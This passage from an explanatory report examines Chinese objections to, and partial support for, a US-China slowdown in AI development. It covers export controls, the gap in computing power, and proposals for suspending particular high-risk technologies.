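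Chinese objections centre on who would have to slow down. ChinaTalk reports that state media accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The argument is older than the current proposals. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Chinese experts blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. When Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry called such ideas double standards and "AI hegemonism", Xiao writes. The ministry was objecting to sanctions on China, however, not to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

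American companies and politicians have given this suspicion some support. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic published a paper about the contest for leadership in AI on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. The company warned that Chinese laboratories could use gaps in export controls to come within a few months of American models. A committee of the House of Representatives had also advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Chinese readers may therefore see an American warning about dangerous AI as another argument for keeping chips from China.

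The gap in computing power makes the concern more serious. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If both countries stopped training larger models but the chip controls stayed in place, the United States could keep building data centres and resume from a stronger position. But a pause would stop the leading American models from improving, giving Chinese companies time to catch up. China's interest in a slowdown would therefore depend on its terms, including whether it covered new data centres and whether each side could check the other's compliance.

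Chinese experts do not all reject restraint. Zeng signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the legal scholar Zhou Hui wants the State Council to be able to suspend particular high-risk technologies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States, publicly invited Zeng and Xue Lan to discuss AI safety and cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

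Xiao and Cai are more cautious. Xiao thinks the idea of an AI race weakens the incentive to be safe, but she expects competition to continue and wants the two governments to manage its dangers. Cai warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence. Xiao says they stress long-term development, safety tests and responsible release rather than a slower pace.

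Zeng's group at the World Internet Conference and Zhou both support stopping particular projects or technologies when the danger is severe enough. Beijing may find this easier to accept than a general slowdown, because most Chinese developers could continue their work.
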